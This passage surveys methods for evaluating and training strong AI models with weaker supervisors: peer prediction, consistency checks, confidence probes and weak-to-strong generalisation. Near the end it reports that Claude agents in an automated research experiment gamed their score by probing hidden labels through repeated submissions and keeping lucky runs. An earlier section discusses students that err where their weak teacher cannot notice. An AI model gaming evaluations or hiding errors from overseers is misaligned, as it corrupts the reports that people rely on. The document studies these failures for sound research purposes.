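Qiu and colleagues reply that developers often need only a comparison, such as whether a new version is better than the last or merely more deceptive. They add that many comparisons could produce ratings like Chatbot Arena's. But those ratings are also relative, so they couldn't show whether a model meets a requirement to be truthful in 95% of cases.

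Peer prediction takes a reasonable amount of computing for small groups. Scoring two 8B models on about 37,000 questions with a 7B expert took 20 to 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 10 to 30 hours for an ordinary judge to mark one model, so the time per model is similar. However, the number of rounds grows with the square of the number of participants, so the large groups recommended to guard against collusion would need a lot of computing.

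A majority vote would take less compute, but it requires short answers that either match or don't. With only two models, it also ties whenever they disagree, whereas peer prediction often identified the honest one.

The method still relies on some ground truth, because the paper recommends choosing an expert by trying several on a small set of tasks with known answers. The experts in the table differed so much that a tester should not skip this step. Even then, the chosen expert may do badly on the harder questions for which nobody has answers.

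### Checking a model against itself

A tester can also check one model without using others, by looking for contradictions among its answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, describe the general case, in which inputs that satisfy a known relation P must have true answers that satisfy a relation Q. If the model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

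Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that over half of US senators will be women in 2035, and a 50% chance that half or fewer will be. These probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%, so at least one is off by ten percentage points or more.

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any person. It rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or mirroring a position without pawns or castling doesn't change the game, so its rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, the program's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, it recommended a move that allowed a checkmate, and its estimate of its winning chances fell from 68% to 0% after that move was played.

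Giving the program eight times as much search reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Looking deliberately for bad positions found up to nine times as many failures as sampling at random. Testers of a strong model should therefore search for contradictions rather than rely on random sampling to find them.

The researchers also had two older language models forecast events. The table gives the share of questions with a violation above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the last column, they instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite.

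| Check | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Records and running totals move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instructions largely fixed the first problem but not the others. The increases in the last column are only about five questions each, so they may be due to chance. Still, a developer who trains a model to pass one check shouldn't assume it will pass the rest.

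A model can pass every check and still be wrong, as Fluri and colleagues accept. A model that answers 50% to every question about probability passes three of the four checks in the table, and one that tells the same lie every time is perfectly consistent. The method's strength is that each contradiction it finds is a definite error, provided the questions are related as the tester thinks. Peer prediction can't give that certainty about any single answer.

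### Predicting errors from the question alone

A third approach predicts which questions a strong model will get wrong. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained a simple probe on a small open model's internal representation of a question. The probe estimated the probability that a stronger model would answer correctly, without access to the stronger model's answer.

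With Llama 3 8B as the small model, the probe had an AUROC of 83.4% for separating the questions the strong model got right from those it got wrong on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. On MMLU the AUROC was 64.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The strong model's accuracy improved by up to 17.9% when it answered only the questions with high estimates.

*Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) claimed that smaller models could predict with high accuracy whether a frontier model would answer correctly. The later paper, which covers six test sets and 15 small models, makes more cautious claims. The probes did worse on questions that need a lot of reasoning and transferred poorly from one test set to another. Size alone did not determine which small model worked best.

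Since the probe doesn't take the answer as input, a persuasive wrong answer cannot affect its prediction. But it also can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, or detect that a model has started to lie. It also needs ground truth, because someone has to mark many of the strong model's answers to train it. Its best use is to reduce the labeling needed later, for example by sorting questions by difficulty for stratified sampling.

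## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

A weak model's labels can also be used to train a strong model. A developer who cannot afford expert labels might have a small model label thousands of answers as safe or unsafe, then train a much larger model to reproduce those labels. The small model finishes labeling before training begins, so training cannot steer the larger model toward new answers that fool the small one, as it could if the small model were supplying the reward.

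Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a large model trained on a smaller model's labels often learns only some of the smaller model's mistakes and ends up more accurate than its teacher. This is called weak-to-strong generalisation.

### Performance gap recovered

The experiment needs three models. The researchers first train a small model, the teacher, on true labels and have it label new examples. They train a strong model, the student, on the teacher's labels alone. Finally, they train another copy of the strong model on true labels to find its ceiling, roughly the best it could do. The student's success is

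performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 points, the student 70 and the ceiling 80, the student has recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 50% of the gap.

This figure doesn't show which answers the student gets right. In a test of 1,000 questions, one student might keep all 600 of its teacher's right answers and add 100, while another might lose 100 of them and add 200. Both recover 50%, but the second student's lost answers could include questions about drug doses, so someone who trusted the teacher on doses could be badly wrong to trust that student.

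The figure also becomes erratic when the ceiling is close to the teacher's score, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports one recovery of 1,537.5% and another of −1,315.4%.

All three scores require true labels, so a developer can measure recovery only on tasks where weak labels were not needed, and has to assume that recovery would be similar on other tasks.

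### Why a student can beat its teacher

Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model already has most of the relevant knowledge from its earlier training, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. Suppose the weaker model sorts film reviews into positive and negative and gets one in five wrong at random. No simple rule reproduces those mistakes, so the strong model learns to tell praise from criticism. But if the weaker model mislabels every sarcastic review, the strong model can learn that mistake as a rule.

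The results varied greatly between tasks. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much compute as training the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or ethics | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, but over 40% for some small gaps |
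| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The last task is the most similar to judging answers, so these results suggest that simply training a strong model on a weak judge's labels is unlikely to produce a strong judge.

Adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels, greatly improved results on the language tasks. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. However, the added term made small students perform slightly worse.

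Training for too long can undo the gain. When the gap between student and teacher was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the first pass through the data was complete. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised recovery by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but identifying the peak requires true labels.

Burns and colleagues warn that the problem may be harder for models more capable than people. Their strong models were pretrained on plenty of text by people who could do these tasks, which may have made the right answers easy to draw out. Future models may also imitate human errors more easily than these models imitated a small model's errors.

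### Do trust properties carry over?

*Generalizing Trust* (Sun, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) examines whether fairness, robustness and privacy improve from teacher to student, as accuracy does. The first version of the paper (Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues, 2025) mainly asked whether the student inherits these properties from the teacher, while the 2026 version puts more weight on the lack of true labels in high-stakes fields. Both versions report the same overall pattern, and the details and figures below come from the first.

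| Property | Data | Measure | How the researchers trained for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | US census records from 1994, used to predict who earns over $50,000 | Difference between the shares of men and women predicted to earn that much | A penalty when predictions vary with sex |
| Robustness to unfamiliar style | Sentences to label as positive or negative, some reworded in styles such as Shakespearean English | Accuracy on the reworded sentences | Random noise in the model's numerical representation of words |
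| Robustness to hostile changes | Six language tasks with inputs altered to cause mistakes | Accuracy on the altered inputs | Altered inputs in the training data |
| Privacy | 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron | How much of an email the model reproduces from its opening | Differential privacy, which clips each example's influence and adds noise |

The researchers compared three strategies: training neither model for the property, training only the teacher for it, and training both. The main teacher had 14 million parameters and the main student 410 million, which is tiny by current standards. For every property except privacy, they also trained a second student with an auxiliary loss much like the confidence term above:

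loss = (1 − α) × mismatch with the teacher's label + α × mismatch with the student's own prediction, rounded to a definite answer

With α = 0, the student learns only from its teacher. A higher α lets it hold on to answers that contradict the teacher's.

In the next table, "yes" means that students were more trustworthy than their teacher, and the ceiling model more trustworthy than the students.

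| Trained for the property | Fairness | Unfamiliar style | Hostile changes | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Teacher only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Teacher and student | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The middle row is the best test of whether students inherit a property from their teacher, because they encountered it only through the teacher's labels. On unfamiliar styles, the teacher scored 72% and its students 75%. But students also beat their teacher when neither model had been trained for robustness, so the larger model may simply be more robust. On hostile changes, special training raised the teacher's score from 71% to 78%. Its students improved too, but did not overtake it. Similarly, students of the fairer teacher were fairer than students of the ordinary one, but no fairer than their own teacher.

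The bottom row is limited evidence of the teacher's contribution, because the researchers trained the student for the property directly. To isolate that contribution, they would have to train a student for fairness on an ordinary teacher's labels, which none of the three strategies does. The combination may still be useful to developers, since it reduced unfairness by up to 60% and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.5%. The trends mostly held for other pairings of model sizes, but students did not surpass a 70-million-parameter teacher on hostile changes, even when both models had been trained to handle them.

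### Why privacy is different

Privacy did not improve from teacher to student under any strategy.

| Trained for privacy | Teacher's extraction rate | Student's extraction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 18% | 45% |
| Teacher only | 14% | 44% |
| Teacher and student | 14% | 26% |

Fairness and robustness are properties of a model's answers, so a student can learn them from its teacher's labels. A teacher that predicts high incomes equally often for men and women gives its student examples of equal treatment. The extraction rate, however, depends on what a model has memorized from its own training data. Differential privacy limited what the teacher memorized from its emails, but it did not cover the separate set of emails the student trained on.

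Larger models also tend to memorise more. Even the ceiling model was no more private than the teacher, so better labels could not have made the student more private than the teacher.

### Errors the teacher cannot see

A student can be more accurate than its teacher and still make its worst mistakes where the teacher would not notice them. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for this in *Super(ficial)-alignment* by giving students two conflicting goals. The students learned from a weak model's labels which of two answers was less harmful. In one version, training also rewarded them for preferring the harmful answer whenever they already leaned that way. In another, they also learned from 4,000 comparisons that favoured the more helpful answer.

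The second goal made students fail some comparisons that they would otherwise have got right. The deception score is the share of these new errors that fall on comparisons that the strong model knows and the weak one doesn't. A model "knows" a comparison if, after training on true labels, it gives the right answer a probability of at least 75%. If the second goal causes 100 new errors and 30 are on comparisons that only the strong model knows, the score is 0.30.

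In the first set of experiments, the scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 with the weakest teacher. The scores rose as the gap between the models widened. They fell somewhat when the weak model trained an intermediate model, which then trained the strong one.

"Deception" is a strong word for this result. The researchers built the conflict into the training, and ran each experiment only once because of the cost. A simpler explanation is that the teacher's labels are least reliable where it lacks knowledge, so training on them pushes the student least towards the right answer on those questions. The competing goal would then change the student's answers there first, even if the student has no information about its teacher's knowledge.

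As a possible remedy, Yang and colleagues kept only labels that were correct and that the teacher was confident in, but the problem remained. This is some evidence against wrong labels as the explanation. However, the filter also removes the examples the teacher was unsure about, which leaves little training data to counteract the competing goal on such questions.

The score also needs a baseline. If 30% of the comparisons are known only to the strong model, randomly scattered errors would give a score of about 0.30, and that share of comparisons grows as the student improves. Yang and colleagues reply that the score grew faster than the share, but they illustrate this with only one teacher. They also concede that, without a competing goal, they could not fully separate deception from the effect of wrong labels.

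Whatever their cause, these errors are a problem for anyone who uses the teacher to check the student. Krumdick and colleagues found that a judge without a reference answer is least reliable on the questions it cannot answer itself.

### When the gain disappears

A student may lose its advantage over its weaker teachers on data unlike its training data. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that plain training often leaves the student worse than its teachers on such data. They propose learning which of several weak teachers to rely on.

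Le and colleagues found a similar weakness in models trained to predict which answers people prefer. Their remedy keeps the student's internal representations close to what they were before training. It helped in most comparisons. One student trained this way beat its teacher by 0.33 points on the data set it had trained on and by 4.69 points on a second, but lost to it by 2.61 points on a third. All three data sets were about helpfulness.

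Theoretical work points to further conditions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the teacher must be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student should not train for too long. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses cases where some groups are scarce in the data. This matters for fairness because a teacher may learn misleading patterns about those groups. In the simplified model of *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the student can beat its teacher at low and high values of one parameter but do worse in between.

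Results are better when accuracy is the only concern. *Trust Functions* (2026) scores each weak label for reliability and trains the strong model only on labels that score high enough. In areas such as world knowledge and quantitative reasoning, the resulting models matched, and sometimes surpassed, models trained on true labels.

### AI agents research the problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a 2026 experiment in which Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for training methods that would recover more of the gap. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the task was to predict which chat answer people preferred. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. After another five days and about $18,000, the copies of Claude reached 97%.

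The agents sometimes cheated. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score, so an agent could change one answer and learn whether the change was right. In a test of 1,000 answers with a 20-point gap between teacher and ceiling, one more right answer raises the recovery by half a percentage point, enough to reveal the label. Agents also tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. On coding tasks they ran the programs to see which worked, and on mathematics tasks one agent had the student choose the most common answer and ignore the teacher.

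Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the company detected and disqualified these entries. The remaining methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. The best one recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, after the researchers adjusted its settings for each. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but lowered performance on coding.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, and gained half a point, which could be due to chance. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had recovered 78%. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the method that recovered 97%.

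The 97% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the agents kept choosing methods by their scores on the same test. The result on mathematics suggests that much of the improvement was real for this pair of models. However, Wen and colleagues found that testing on harder questions from the same field did not expose tricks that work only on one data set, because those questions often shared the same pattern. They recommend testing on entirely new data sets.

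### Testing the student itself

A tester who trusts a weak model has no reason to trust a strong model just because it was trained on the weak model's labels. The strong model needs its own evaluation, graded by something other than the weak model. To check privacy, the tester has to try extracting the strong model's own training data from it.

For the other properties, the tester should label extra answers to questions on which the teacher was unsure. Suppose these make up 10% of the test, and the student is safe on 70% of them and on 98% of the rest. Its overall score of 95.2% doesn't show how much worse it does on the unsure questions. A random sample of 200 answers would include only about 20 of these questions, so the standard error of their score would be about 10 points. Labelling 100 answers from each group reduces that to 4.6 points, and the tester can still estimate the overall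 score by weighting the groups 10% and 90%.
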